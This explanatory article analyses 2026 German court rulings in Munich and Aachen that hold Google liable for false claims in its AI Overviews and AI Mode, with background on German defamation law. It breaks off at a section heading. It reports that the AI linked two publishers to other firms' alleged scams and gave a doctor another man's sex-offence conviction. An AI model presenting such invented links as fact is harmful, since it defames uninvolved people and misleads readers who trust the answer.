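# German court rulings on Google's liability for false AI answers built from accurate facts

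## What was reported in October 2026, and the German law behind it

In 2026 two German regional courts ordered Google to stop showing specific false statements written by its search engine's AI. In both cases the AI had attached facts about one person or company to another. On 29 October 2026 the search consultant Duane Forrester compared the two cases in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who work on search rankings. Forrester concluded that judges in Munich and Aachen now treat an AI-written answer as the platform's own statement, and that such an answer can be false even when each fact in it is correct.

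"The platform" here means only Google. Both courts are regional courts (Landgericht, abbreviated LG), which are the first to hear larger civil cases and whose rulings do not bind other courts. Each issued an interim injunction, a fast, provisional order to stop doing something, and neither awarded damages. The Munich judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), concerned two publishers that Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked to other companies' alleged scams. The Aachen order of 24 September 2026 concerned Google's AI Mode, which had wrongly attributed another man's criminal case to a doctor.

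There are probably more than two rulings. Also in October 2026, etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reported a September 2025 interim injunction from Hamburg over a false statement in an AI Overview. The courts do not all agree. Forrester points to a Berlin court that in June 2026 treated AI Overviews as a new format of search result. Google announced an appeal against the Munich judgment and then settled, so no higher court reviewed it. Google can still challenge the Aachen order.

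The remark about true facts fits the Aachen case better than the Munich one. The criminal proceedings in the Aachen case were real but involved somebody else. The Munich court found no connection between the publishers and the other companies, and it did not need to decide whether those companies had cheated anyone.

### AI Overviews, AI Mode and a list of links

An ordinary Google search lists web pages that other people wrote, ranked by their likely relevance to the words a user types, with a link and a short extract for each. If two pages are about different people with similar careers, the reader sees two entries and has to work out which is which.

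An AI Overview ("Übersicht mit KI" in German) is a summary that Google shows above its search results. LG München I described it as running text with link symbols beside individual passages. Clicking a symbol opens a box of search results that may serve as a reference for that passage, and a three-dot menu opens another box with explanations about the source. AI Mode ("KI-Modus") is a separate part of Google Search in which an AI writes whole answers of its own, as the lawyer Clemens Pfitzer explains in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026). Users can also ask follow-up questions there.

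The two products work in much the same way. The judges in the Berlin trademark case, LG Berlin II (2026), explained that a generative model has learned patterns and structures from its training data. When a query arrives, the system draws on web pages that third parties have published. The model then calculates a string of words that will very probably fit the query and that follows the system's instructions for summarising the pages. It does this afresh for every query, so nobody can count on getting the same answer twice. Pfitzer advises anyone who wants to complain to save a screenshot with the search term, date and time, because the text may be gone at the next attempt.

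Google plays down the difference between an AI Overview and a list of links. After the Munich judgment, the company said that it designs AI Overviews to reflect the information available on the web, according to mobiFlip's *Google haftet für falsche Aussagen in der KI-Übersicht*. Most of the German argument depends on whether that description is correct. If it is, an AI Overview is a more convenient way of pointing to other people's pages, and the law on search engines ought to cover it. If the system makes statements that no page contains, the comparison with a list is hard to sustain.

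Readers mostly stop at the answer. Forrester cites figures from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, showing that when an AI summary appeared, users clicked a link inside it in 1% of searches and an ordinary result in 8%, against 15% when there was no summary. The Munich judges began with the text itself, which had its own wording and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. They also observed that users have little reason to check a self-contained answer, but Forrester overstates the role of user behaviour in the reasoning when it presents it as exactly why courts treat the answer as the platform's speech.

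### The claim to stop a statement

The Munich judges noted that the parts of the European Union's AI Act that already applied gave an affected party only the option of complaining to a market surveillance authority, and that this left all other remedies intact. They therefore turned to two provisions of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch), which dates from 1900.

Section 823 protects certain rights against unlawful injury. German courts include the personality right, which is the right to respect for one's person and reputation. They derive it from the guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality in Articles 1 and 2 of the constitution. Companies have a narrower version, which protects their standing as businesses and employers. Section 1004 was written for property owners. If a neighbour keeps flooding an owner's land, the owner can demand that the neighbour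 stop, and can sue for an order if more flooding is likely. Courts apply the same rule by analogy to reputation, so anyone injured by an unlawful statement can demand that the other side stop making or spreading it.

This claim does not require fault. Damages under section 823 compensate for harm that somebody has done intentionally or negligently, but an order to stop is meant to end an interference, which is no less harmful because nobody intended it. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest court for civil cases, applied this to a search engine in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). The person liable is the "disturber" (Störer), meaning anyone who has brought about the interference or whose conduct gives reason to fear one. The disturber is liable regardless of fault, even without knowing the circumstances that make the statement unlawful. For an automated system,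 this means the claim does not require that any Google employee chose the offending sentence or even saw it.

The claimant must show a danger of repetition. The defendant can remove that danger, usually by signing a declaration that promises to stop and to pay a penalty for any repeat violation. Changing the text is a weaker response, though Google argued in Munich that its system had since revised the overview.

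German courts distinguish direct from indirect disturbers. Without this distinction, every contributor to an unlawful statement would be liable on the same terms, even the internet provider and the maker of the web browser. A direct disturber commits the infringement by its own conduct. An indirect disturber deliberately contributes to someone else's infringement, for instance by providing a platform, although it had the legal means to prevent it. Courts hold an indirect disturber liable only if it has also breached a duty to check. The extent of that duty depends on what they can reasonably expect of the business, and for most online services it begins when a complaint arrives.

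A search engine's liability depends on whether the content is its own. In its second leading ruling on Google, BGH (2018), the Federal Court of Justice held that own content includes third-party material that the operator has "adopted" (sich zu eigen gemacht). An operator adopts content when it visibly takes responsibility for what it says. The court asks how a sensible average user would see this, considering all the circumstances, and warns judges to be slow to assume that an operator identifies with other people's words.

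For this test, the 2018 ruling cites an April 2017 judgment, whose facts are reproduced in the legal database Omnilex (2017). A patient had published a report about an operation, and the clinic's side demanded its removal. The defendant edited the report without consulting the patient, and so was no longer simply passing it on. It inserted the words "because of my particular constitution" into a sentence about what went wrong, deleted a remark that files had been seized, and told the complainant that it saw no need to do more.

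An operator can adopt a statement only if a third party made it first, because a statement the operator composed is already its own. The Munich publishers argued that the AI Overviews were Google's own statements in this sense. Google replied that it merely displayed third-party information automatically and did not adopt it, which would make it an indirect disturber at most.

### Fact and opinion

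Not every damaging statement is unlawful. A court must first establish how an unprejudiced and sensible public would understand the statement, regardless of what the author intended or how the person who feels attacked reads it. The court starts with the wording, then considers the context, so far as readers could see it.

Next the court decides whether the statement is one of fact or opinion. Evidence can prove or disprove a statement of fact, such as a claim that a company has changed its name. The person concerned must normally put up with a true statement of fact, however unpleasant, but does not have to put up with a false one. An opinion can be neither true nor false. The constitutional guarantee of free expression protects it even when it is harsh and unfounded, and the court weighs that protection against the personality right in each case.

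Many sentences combine fact and opinion. Calling a firm's methods dubious is a judgment, but readers will also assume that something happened to justify it. If the two elements cannot be separated without distorting the meaning, and the evaluation dominates, German courts treat the whole statement as opinion, which favours the speaker. But they give less weight to an opinion based on facts that turn out to be untrue than to one with a sound basis. This matters for AI answers because a system that has confused two companies may then judge the wrong one. LG München I added that a machine-generated opinion does not express anyone's conviction. The court saw it as primarily a commercial activity and therefore gave less weight to Google's interest in free expression.

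### Interim injunctions and fines

A full civil action in Germany can take years, and a false statement at the top of a search page does damage in the meantime, so a claimant can ask for an interim injunction. The matter must be urgent, and a claimant who waits too long after discovering the statement risks losing for that reason alone. Pfitzer notes that in the Aachen case, less than four weeks passed between the doctor learning of the answer and the court's order.

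The standard of proof is lower than in a full trial. The claimant has to make the facts credible, and a sworn written statement can be enough. The Munich publishers submitted one to show that they had no connection with the companies in the overview. Google did not counter it with a specific account of its own, so the court treated the connection as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings. These courts have not held a full inquiry with witnesses and experts. When they call a statement untrue, they mean that one side has credibly shown it to be untrue and the other has failed to undermine that evidence.

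A court may decide with or without hearing the other side. The Munich court held a hearing on 23 April 2026 and gave judgment five weeks later. The Aachen court issued its order without first hearing from Google, although it had before it Google's earlier refusals to act.

The 250,000 euros mentioned in reports of both cases is the maximum fine for each breach of a court order under section 890 of the Code of Civil Procedure. No fine has been imposed so far. If the court cannot collect a fine, it can order detention instead. It can also order detention of up to six months without first imposing a fine, with an overall maximum of two years. If the defendant is a company, its managers would serve the detention. The court sets the actual fine only after a breach, and the money goes to the state, not the claimant.

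An interim injunction settles little, as the early history of the autocomplete case shows. On 12 May 2010 the claimants obtained an interim injunction against two search suggestions. Google's contact in Germany received it on 27 May, and the suggestions disappeared. Google then declined to sign a closing declaration, the document by which a defendant accepts an interim order as final. The claimants brought an ordinary action over the same complaint, also asking for their legal costs and money compensation. They lost before the Regional Court in Cologne in October 2011 and again on appeal in May 2012. The Federal Court of Justice revived their case three years after the first order.

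### The autocomplete ruling of 2013

The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing, and the company's founder and chief executive. Google had introduced autocomplete in April 2009. It suggests word combinations as a user types, which an algorithm selects partly by counting what other users have searched for. In May 2010 the founder discovered that the suggestions for his own name included "Scientology" and "fraud". He said that he had no connection with Scientology and had committed no fraud, and that nobody had opened an investigation against him. The claimants also said that no search result linked him to Scientology or fraud. The Federal Court of Justice had to assume in the appeal that these statements were true.

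The appeal court in Cologne had dismissed the claim because it thought a search suggestion does not really assert anything. It reasoned that users gather at most that other people have typed these words together, or that the words occur together on some page, and that the founder had to accept both statements because they were true.

The BGH disagreed because people looking for information do not take the suggestions for random words. Google built the function to be helpful, assuming that frequent word combinations reflect real connections, and they often do. A user who sees a person's name followed by "fraud" will therefore conclude that the two are connected. The word need not mean the precise criminal offence, but an average reader takes it to mean at least that somebody has cheated another person in a morally reprehensible way, which is specific enough to be false.

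The court then attributed the statement to Google because Google's program, not a third party, had analysed users' behaviour and formed the combinations. The suggestions were Google's own content, so the statutory exemptions for companies that transmit or store other people's information did not apply. Those exemptions were then in the German Telemedia Act; their present counterpart is the hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act. The English summary in Stanford's WILMap, *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, describes Google as a creator of content in this case and not an intermediary.

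Google was not automatically liable, for a reason that later courts have found the hardest part of the ruling to classify. The judges considered developing and running the software a legitimate business, which the constitution protects. The software was not aimed at defaming anybody, and a harmful combination could arise only because users had typed certain words. The judges therefore faulted Google for an omission, namely not taking enough precautions against suggestions that violate other people's rights. Under German law, liability for an omission depends on what the defendant could have done and what one can reasonably demand of it.

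The court held that Google could not be expected to check every suggestion in advance, because that would make a search engine with such a function impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, to run. It accepted that a preventive filter might be necessary and feasible in some areas, such as child pornography, but no filter could catch every conceivable injury to a reputation. Google's duty to check therefore begins only when it learns of the infringement, and from then on it must also prevent further infringements of that kind.

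On that basis, the judges set aside the Cologne judgment and sent the case back, so the claimants had not yet won. The appeal court still had to decide whether Google had breached its duty after the founder complained, and whether he was entitled to monetary compensation, which German courts grant for violations of personality rights only within narrow limits.

In the 2013 autocomplete ruling, the court treated whose statement something is and when liability for it begins as separate questions, which reports on the AI cases tend to confuse. It held that autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google was liable for them only after notice. A court that calls an AI answer Google's own statement could still apply the same limit, on the grounds that Google cannot be expected to review every answer beforehand. In Munich and Aachen, the claimants had complained to Google before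 they went to court, so a notice rule would not have protected Google in either case.

### The search results ruling of 2018

The second case concerned plain links. The two claimants worked in IT services and as self-employed sales agents. Associated Press' *German appeals court says Google doesn't have to check links* (2018) describes them as a couple. Other internet users had verbally attacked them on several websites over their alleged role in an online forum. When they complained, Google asked for the exact links and removed some of them. The claimants also sought an order that Google no longer make the pages findable, a filter to keep such pages out of future results, the authors' identities, and damages. The first court granted the order for some of the links. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne dismissed the entire claim in 2016, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the dismissal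 on 27 February 2018.

Google was not a direct disturber, because the pages were not its own content. Other people had put them online, and Google's crawler, a program that goes through the web page by page, had only found them. Its algorithms had then sorted them into an index. Including a page in an index does not mean adopting its content.

That left liability as an indirect disturber. The BGH had already developed a rule that companies hosting other people's posts need not check them before publication but become responsible once they know of an infringement. In 2018 it extended this rule to search engines and relaxed it further.

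The first is the usefulness of search engines. In a passage that the Munich court later quoted, the judges wrote that individuals could not make sensible use of the internet without them because there is too much data. A general duty to monitor the results, they wrote, would call into question a business model that the law approves and society wants. Presiding judge Gregor Galke, who had also signed the autocomplete ruling, said that making Google check every link would paralyse the service and that "a general responsibility to regulate is incompatible with the function of search engines", the Associated Press reported.

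When a review portal receives a complaint, it can forward it to the review's author, wait for a reply and compare the two accounts, because it knows its users or can at least write to them. A search engine normally has no legal relationship with the people whose pages it lists, so it cannot do this and hears only the complainant's side. Yet whether a statement violates someone's personality right depends on weighing that person's reputation against the freedom of expression of others, which is often difficult even for a court that has heard all sides.

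If the law nevertheless made the operator liable for every unlawful page that somebody had reported, the operator would avoid trouble by removing links to whatever anybody complained about. Lawful pages would vanish from the results because they looked problematic at first sight, a danger the court called "overblocking". Removing a link would also hide the entire article, even if the complaint concerned only one sentence.

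Lawyers cite the case for the resulting rule that a search engine operator has to act only after a specific notice has made it aware of an infringement that is obvious and clearly recognisable at first glance. The operator needs the notice to know where to look among its innumerable indexed pages. Because the infringement must be obvious, the operator does not have to weigh the interests involved, which it is badly placed to do. If the infringement is less than obvious, the operator may leave the link in place, and the person concerned has to pursue the author.

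The claimants failed on this point. The judges conceded that the insults were extremely harsh and injured the claimants' honour. But the insults were connected to a real dispute about the forum and matched the prevailing tone on those pages, which weighed against an infringement that anybody could recognise at a glance. Without liability as a disturber, there was no basis for a filter or damages. The claims for the authors' names and under the data protection law of the time also failed.

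The 2018 standard does not govern every request to a search engine. Private individuals can also demand the removal of a result under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In BGH (2022), where a convicted murderer wanted Google to remove a link, the Federal Court of Justice set aside an appeal judgment that had applied the 2018 standard and sent the case back. The regulation protects only natural persons, not companies, so the Munich publishers had to rely on the Civil Code.

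Both sides in Munich cited both rulings. An AI Overview resembles an autocomplete suggestion because Google's own program puts the words together, but it also resembles a results page because the material comes from other people's websites. But not all the reasons for leniency in 2018 apply to AI Overviews. An operator can check whether an AI answer matches its sources by comparing the two, without contacting the people who wrote the sources.

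Even under the lenient rule, a search engine must act when it is notified of an obvious infringement. The BGH's examples include child pornography, calls for violence, hate speech and obvious confusions of one person with another. A person who sends Google clear proof that an AI answer has confused them with someone else might therefore win under the law of 2018, without any court having to decide whether the answer is Google's own statement.

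## Munich: two publishers linked to other companies' alleged scams

The Munich publishers complained to Google before going to court, but Google denied that their complaint revealed an obvious infringement. It said it had no way of knowing whether the publishers were connected to the other companies in the AI Overview. This defence might have succeeded under the 2018 rule for search results. However, the Regional Court found that the overview was Google's own statement and that the 2018 rule did not cover it, so it did not decide whether the infringement was obvious.

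### The searches and the complaint

The claimants are a publishing house and its subsidiary, both based in Munich. The parent company has twelve imprints and sells their publications through an online shop. The subsidiary mainly publishes books and magazines about technology and history.

The case before LG München I began with a search on 20 January 2026 for the shop's name and the word "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam. Google did not dispute that its autocomplete function suggested the second word once users had entered the name.

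The AI Overview opened with "Yes". According to the text that followed, the shop was known for dubious business practices, drew customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly taken out, and kept changing its name so that people could not trace it. Two other companies were named in brackets, as if they belonged to the same business. The overview then listed signs of the alleged scam and gave practical advice, such as objecting to payment demands by registered letter and consulting a specialist lawyer. It ended with a warning to be extremely careful. The court later prohibited almost all of these accusations, which were false or unproven.

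A search on 26 January produced a different text with much the same message. It also began with "Yes", but it presented one of the other companies as an alternative name for the shop. It added an accusation about invoices for "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls that many recipients could not remember. The court treated this as untrue.

Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about someone else and did not mention the publishers. One of the other companies had a name similar to the shop's, which may explain the error, but the judges did not investigate how the system had produced it.

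On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, also by email, demanding that it stop showing the text and sign a declaration that it would do so. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February another search produced an overview that resembled the earlier ones in essential points. On 24 February Google asked for further information.

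In the meantime, newer versions of the overview had added a note not to confuse the business with a "dubious" one that appeared in similar contexts. Google's system could evidently distinguish the companies, at least some of the time. But the corrected text still contained an accusation, now against a company that was not a party to the case and could not defend itself there.

Google relied on this change at the hearing on 23 April. It argued that machine learning had revised the overview, so Google had done whatever checking the law required, and there was neither a danger of repetition nor any urgency. In their judgment of 28 May, the judges rejected this argument because Google had signed no declaration and, even on its own account of how the overviews vary, could not rule out that the old statements would return.

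Google also argued that the application was too vague because it did not specify the search terms, but the court considered the attached screenshots precise enough. Google said neither company could claim an injury to its own rights, because the overview did not name the parent and mentioned the subsidiary only in brackets. The judges found both companies recognisable. The court also had to establish that the overviews had appeared, which is harder when a system rewrites the text for every query. It accepted the publishers' evidence, which consisted of emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a complete first page of results.

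### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

The judges rejected Google's main defence, that it merely displayed other people's information, partly because the overview had its own wording and structure. It began with an emphatic yes to the query, and its summary was followed by signs of the alleged scam and advice on what to do. The judges found this arrangement on none of the linked pages.

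The judges gave more weight to the content. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to the other companies or included the claim that they frequently switched between these names. The judges also reasoned that if Google had merely displayed search results, the law firm's article, which did not mention the publishers, would hardly have appeared at all, and certainly not as the first source.

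The court treated a statement composed by software as Google's own because Google introduced the AI and offers it to users, and because nobody else has any influence over the service or its algorithms.

The judges did not say whether form or content alone would have been enough to make an AI Overview Google's own statement. If form is enough, every AI Overview qualifies, including one that faithfully summarises its sources. If content is decisive, Google is responsible as author only for claims that the overview's sources do not contain. An editor, not the court, wrote the headnote in the Bavarian legal database that describes AI Overviews in general as the operator's own content.

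In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Giovanni Vetrugno, who teaches private law in Milan, considers the falsehood in this case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Part of that theory was not new, because the autocomplete ruling had already treated Google's suggestions as Google's own content. The Munich judgment is unusual in how it deals with the limits that the Federal Court of Justice had placed on Google's liability.

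### Why the rulings of 2013 and 2018 did not protect Google

The 2018 ruling was lenient on search engines mainly because they have no contact with authors and the internet depends on them. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews.

The court wrote that to check an overview, Google only has to compare its text with the pages it is based on, if necessary through automated controls. Such a comparison would have exposed the invented link even to someone who knew nothing about the German publishing trade, because the law firm's article did not mention the publishers. The court did not examine how automated controls would work or how many errors they would catch.

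On the internet's dependence on search engines, the judges pointed out that the list of links already makes the amount of data online manageable. The AI overview sorts and evaluates the material again, using a system whose workings users cannot see. Many people may find the overview convenient, but they can search without it.

The autocomplete ruling was harder to distinguish, because it also concerned text generated by Google's own program. The Munich judges distinguished it because an overview gives users an answer, while autocomplete suggests a query. The publishers objected to the paragraphs that appeared after someone accepted the suggested word "scam", not to the suggestion itself.

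This is the weakest step in the reasoning. The Federal Court of Justice had limited Google's liability for autocomplete because checking every suggestion in advance was difficult, and checking answers several paragraphs long is, if anything, harder. This difficulty remains even though an error in a full answer does more harm, since readers take more from it than from a suggested search term.

The judges came closer to addressing this problem when they considered whether liability would endanger search itself, a concern in both earlier rulings. Google had argued at the hearing that liability for such statements would make it impossible to use AI in search engines. The court did not accept this, because Google had neither explained it in detail nor offered any evidence. The search engine would in any case still work without AI Overviews. Another court could reach a different conclusion if Google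 presented evidence of what checking would cost and how it would affect the product.

### The argument that users can check the sources

Google also argued that sensible users could see from the links beside the text that the overview summarised other people's pages, and would understand that Google took no responsibility for the content. It said they could open the pages and compare. Google's lawyers added at the hearing that users generally know they have to do this, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly. The Decoder, which reported the case in June in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), called this a remarkable statement given how widely Google shows these overviews.

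The court replied that links cannot show that a statement comes from other people if those people never made it. It accepted that users could compare the overview with its sources and might even know they should. But a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the audience could have found the truth through further research.

Under a rule that German courts developed for newspapers, a publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. Courts have extended the rule to teasers on websites and in apps, the short texts meant to make readers click. The Munich judges saw no reason to treat an AI Overview differently. The overview made sense without the links and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Google praised the overview for making searches easier, but the judges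 noted that much of this benefit would be lost if everybody had to check every link.

The comparison with newspapers, if anything, favors Google. Someone who buys the paper and reads the article will find the correction there, but a user who opened the law firm's article would have found a warning about someone else. That user could have spotted the mistake only if they already knew that the companies were separate.

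Because the judges mentioned the lack of a prominent warning, Google could add one to every overview and try the argument again. It would still have to explain why a general warning should excuse a specific accusation that none of its sources contained.

### Does Google become liable only after a complaint?

Paragraph 45 of the judgment leaves Google's direct liability for its AI Overviews less certain than most headlines made it sound. After rejecting Google's comparison with ordinary search, the judges wrote that one might consider requiring Google to check a particular statement only after somebody has pointed out that it may be unlawful. They did not decide the point, because the publishers had undisputedly complained by email and through Google's form, and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources.

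The remark is surprising because a duty to check normally applies only to indirect disturbers. But two paragraphs later the judges call Google a direct disturber and hold that it cannot rely on either the hosting exemption or the notice-and-takedown rule for search engines.

The law firm SKW Schwarz reads the ruling as making the provider liable, in principle, as if it had written the content itself. That is a natural reading of the conclusion, but paragraph 45 leaves open whether Google may publish an accusation and wait for a complaint, which an author usually may not do.

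A company that finds a false overview and applies for an injunction without first contacting Google can win if Google is liable like any other author. If Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint, the application fails, at least as long as Google reacts properly once it learns of the problem.

The judges firmly rejected the requirement that the infringement be obvious. Google had argued that the warning letter did not prove an infringement at first glance, because Google could not tell whether the companies were connected and the letter did not explain why the other accusations were untrue. The court held that this was no excuse, since Google could check the text against its sources. At a minimum, Google must therefore look into a complaint about an AI Overview even if the infringement takes some work to recognise. The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested, but it is still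 a large change for anyone whose complaint Google cannot verify at a glance.

The court supported this by arguing that victims would otherwise lack legal protection. Someone defamed by an ordinary web page can sue its author, but an invented connection has no author to sue. The law firm had written nothing about the publishers, so they could not demand that it stop. If Google had to act only on obvious infringements, the victim would have nobody to sue over a false statement that required closer examination.

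This argument is hard to answer when the link is invented. But it doesn't show that Google should be liable before anyone complains, since a victim who only has to email Google first still has a remedy. The argument is also weaker when the accusation does appear on someone's web page, as some of the accusations in the Munich overview did.

### Opinions that nobody holds

The judges sorted the accusations into fact and opinion, and treated the most damaging one, that the publishers used scams and dubious practices or were known for them, as an opinion. It had a factual core, because a business can be "known for" something only if many people have heard about it, but it was mainly a value judgment. This might have helped Google, because treating a statement as opinion normally favours the speaker.

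Google still lost when the court balanced the two sides' interests. The accusation affected the publishers' core business, selling books and magazines to people who have to trust them with an order. It also rested mainly on the supposed connection with the other companies, which the court treated as untrue. Two months earlier, in March 2026, the Federal Court of Justice had again protected a critical rating for which nobody could supply verifiable reasons. The Munich judges thought their case was different because the overview included reasons, and they were false.

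The court accepted that Google, although a foreign company, can in principle rely on the constitutional guarantee of free expression. But it gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it.

If other courts follow this reasoning, an AI answer will get less protection than the same sentence in a customer's review. That makes sense if free expression exists mainly for the benefit of speakers. But readers also have an interest in seeing harsh judgments about businesses, and the court did not consider whether readers lose something when a search engine has reason to avoid such judgments. The point made little difference in this case, because the court would probably have ruled against an opinion with a false basis anyway.

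### What the court prohibited and what it refused

The parent company challenged ten statements and won on eight. The subsidiary challenged nine and won on seven, because the accusation about telephone calls concerned only the parent. Every accusation in the table is false or unproven.

| Accusation against the publishers | Fact or opinion | Decision and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using scams or dubious practices, or being known for them | Opinion | Prohibited; its main basis was the untrue link to other companies |
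| Having a connection with those companies | Fact | Prohibited; the publishers had sworn evidence and Google had no specific answer |
| Luring customers into "subscription traps" | Mostly opinion | Prohibited; it had no basis in true facts |
| Sending invoices after telephone calls that never took place (parent only) | Fact | Prohibited; it came from an article about somebody else |
| Demanding money from customers who had already paid | Fact | Prohibited; Google could not show that it was true |
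| Often changing names and web addresses to avoid identification | Fact | Prohibited; same reason |
| Failing to unlock digital content that customers had paid for | Fact | Prohibited; same reason |
| Being unreachable by telephone and ignoring letters | Fact | Prohibited; same reason |
| Working with a particular debt collection firm | Fact | Refused; the publishers had not shown that it was untrue |
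| Selling subscriptions by dubious means and collecting debts | Opinion | Refused; the court did not find this statement in the overviews |

The burden of proof explains much of this pattern. A claimant normally has to show that a statement is untrue. But if a factual claim can seriously damage someone's reputation, German courts follow the criminal law on defamation and require the speaker to show that it is true. Google therefore had to prove the accusations about payments, names, digital content and unanswered letters, and failed to do so. Working with a debt collector is not disreputable, so the publishers had to show that this claim was untrue. They lost on this point because their sworn statement did not mention it.

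The last refusal is puzzling. The judges held that neither overview contained the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions by dubious means and pursued debts. At most, they reasoned, a reader might have formed that opinion, and the court cannot prohibit someone else's opinion. Yet the judgment reproduces a screenshot of the 20 January overview, which ends with a sentence in almost exactly these words. Grammatically, that sentence refers to a "known scheme", not the company. The judges may have had this in mind, but they did not say so.

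### Were the facts accurate?

The Munich court did not go as far as finding that the AI had attached true statements about some disreputable companies to two honest ones. The case would fit Forrester's headline in Search Engine Journal, that accurate facts can still produce a false AI answer, only if this had happened.

The court treated the connection between the companies as untrue, based on the publishers' sworn statement. Neither the linked pages nor Google's exhibits suggested a connection.

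The judges had no reason to consider whether the law firm's warning about the other companies was justified. They did not find that those companies were dubious, and the companies had no opportunity to respond. Some reports nevertheless described them that way. The Decoder called them "genuinely sketchy", and *Landgericht München*, a news agency report in the Protestant weekly Sonntagsblatt, said the AI had mixed information about dubious companies with information about the claimants.

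Some of the overview's accusations did have a source that concerned the right company. Google submitted reviews from several portals in which customers complained of unfriendly service and of subscriptions they had paid for but not received. According to Google, the parent company had always answered with the same standard reply. Users of discussion forums wrote about unjustified reminders and debt collection, late deliveries, and changes of name and web address.

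The reviews did not help Google. They were irrelevant to the "subscription traps" accusation because the customers were unhappy with subscriptions they had knowingly taken out. For the remaining accusations, the judges held that a few reviews by unknown users do not show that a claim is true. Review portals check posts only if somebody complains, and Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked anything. Google also could not say that it was only passing on what customers had written, because it had used their complaints to formulate its own statements, whose wording did not appear in any review. To that extent, it had adopted the complaints.

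The court's ruling on the customer complaints may reach further than its ruling on the invented link, which reports of the judgment have concentrated on. If Google had compared the overview with its sources, as the court said it should, it would have discovered the false connection with the other companies. It would also have found reviews that lent some support to the complaints about payments and digital content, but it would still have been liable for those statements. An operator can therefore be liable when its system accurately summarises unverified complaints and presents the result as fact, as well as when the system confuses two companies. It is uncertain how far this extends, because the overview made general claims about how the publishers behaved, and the judges did not say how they would have treated a sentence such as "some customers on review sites complain that they could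 not open digital content".

In the Munich case, the AI combined a law firm's warning about someone else with unverified customer complaints about the company in question. It also linked businesses that, on the evidence before the court, were unrelated. "Accurate facts" is therefore a poor description of the case.

### Costs and territorial reach

Google must pay 80% of the court costs and 80% of the publishers' legal fees. The parent and the subsidiary must each pay 10% of the court costs and 10% of Google's legal fees, because they lost on some of the statements.

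Google had asked the court to limit any order to Germany, but the judges declined. They cited the EU regulation on jurisdiction and the recognition of judgments, which allows a company harmed by an online publication to sue in the member state where its centre of interests is, and requires the other member states to recognise the judgment. The order therefore also applies when a user in Vienna searches for the shop.

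The court's reasoning on this point is one paragraph long. A rule requiring other countries to recognise a judgment does not by itself determine how far a court's order should extend, and the judges applied only German law to the statements. They did not discuss countries outside the EU, where the regulation does not apply.

### Google's response, the appeal and the settlement

Google's first public statement appeared in The Decoder on 11 June. The company said it invested heavily in the quality of AI Overviews, that the overwhelming majority were accurate, and that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final. It conceded that an overview could occasionally miss context or misinterpret a page, as other search features could. It also repeated its argument that people "can dig deeper and verify", which the court had rejected two weeks earlier.

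Google soon announced an appeal. A spokesman told Reuters that the company disagreed with the ruling and that the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews display web content, as reported by Foo (2026) in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*. That description fits the order, which prohibits particular statements about two companies. It fits the court's reasons less well, because the judges relied on features that most AI Overviews share, such as having their own wording and structure and using an algorithm that Google alone controls. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* objected that Google had not explained what separates this supposedly unrepresentative answer from AI Overviews as a whole. The site expected Google to cite the Berlin decision in its appeal.

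Google had one month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, and either side could still have sought a full trial in ordinary proceedings, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. A higher court could have decided whether Google is liable for false AI answers before anyone complains about them. It could also have examined evidence of how liability would affect AI search, which Google had failed to provide the first time.

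That did not happen, because the parties reportedly settled out of court. Forrester and the Spanish technology site Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* both attribute this news to The Decoder, so neither independently confirms it. According to Xataka, neither Google nor the publishing house would say whether money had changed hands or why the case had ended. Nothing suggests that Google accepted the court's reasoning. It may have had good reason to settle with two publishers rather than risk a binding precedent for every German business that appears in an AI Overview.

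Other courts could still use the judgment, however. The *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, Germany's leading legal weekly, had printed it, and the judges in Aachen relied on it less than four months after the Munich ruling.

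## Aachen: a doctor given another man's criminal case

The Aachen court had an easier case than the Munich court. The false statements were about a criminal conviction and a dismissal, which are matters of fact, and the court already knew that the criminal case concerned another man. But the court decided without hearing Google, so its legal reasoning has been tested less than that of the Munich judgment it draws on.

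### The search and the false answer

The doctor had left a hospital post in the summer of 2026. On 28 August, a colleague told him that searching Google for his name and the word "Freistellung" produced a detailed answer in AI Mode. German employers use the word, which means a release from duties, when someone stays on the payroll but no longer comes to work, sometimes because of an accusation but often just because the contract is ending.

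*Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) notes that the answer read like a factual report. It falsely stated that the doctor had committed a sexual offence, that his employer had suspended and dismissed him for it, that a court had given him a suspended sentence, and that he had left with a severance payment. Nobody had filed a criminal complaint against him, and there had been no proceedings or conviction. Search Engine Journal reported that when users added words such as "termination" or "court proceedings", AI Mode produced similar accounts several paragraphs long.

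AI Mode linked newspaper articles as sources for all this, but the articles did not name the doctor or support what AI Mode had written about him. Xataka's headline wrongly presents the case as one about AI answers without links, although its own account mentions the linked articles.

Google had argued in Munich that users can open the links and check the answer. That would have done little to protect the doctor. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's name, and if these articles did so, a reader who opened one would have found a matching story about an unnamed man and might well have concluded that AI Mode had identified him.

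### Two complaints in eighteen days

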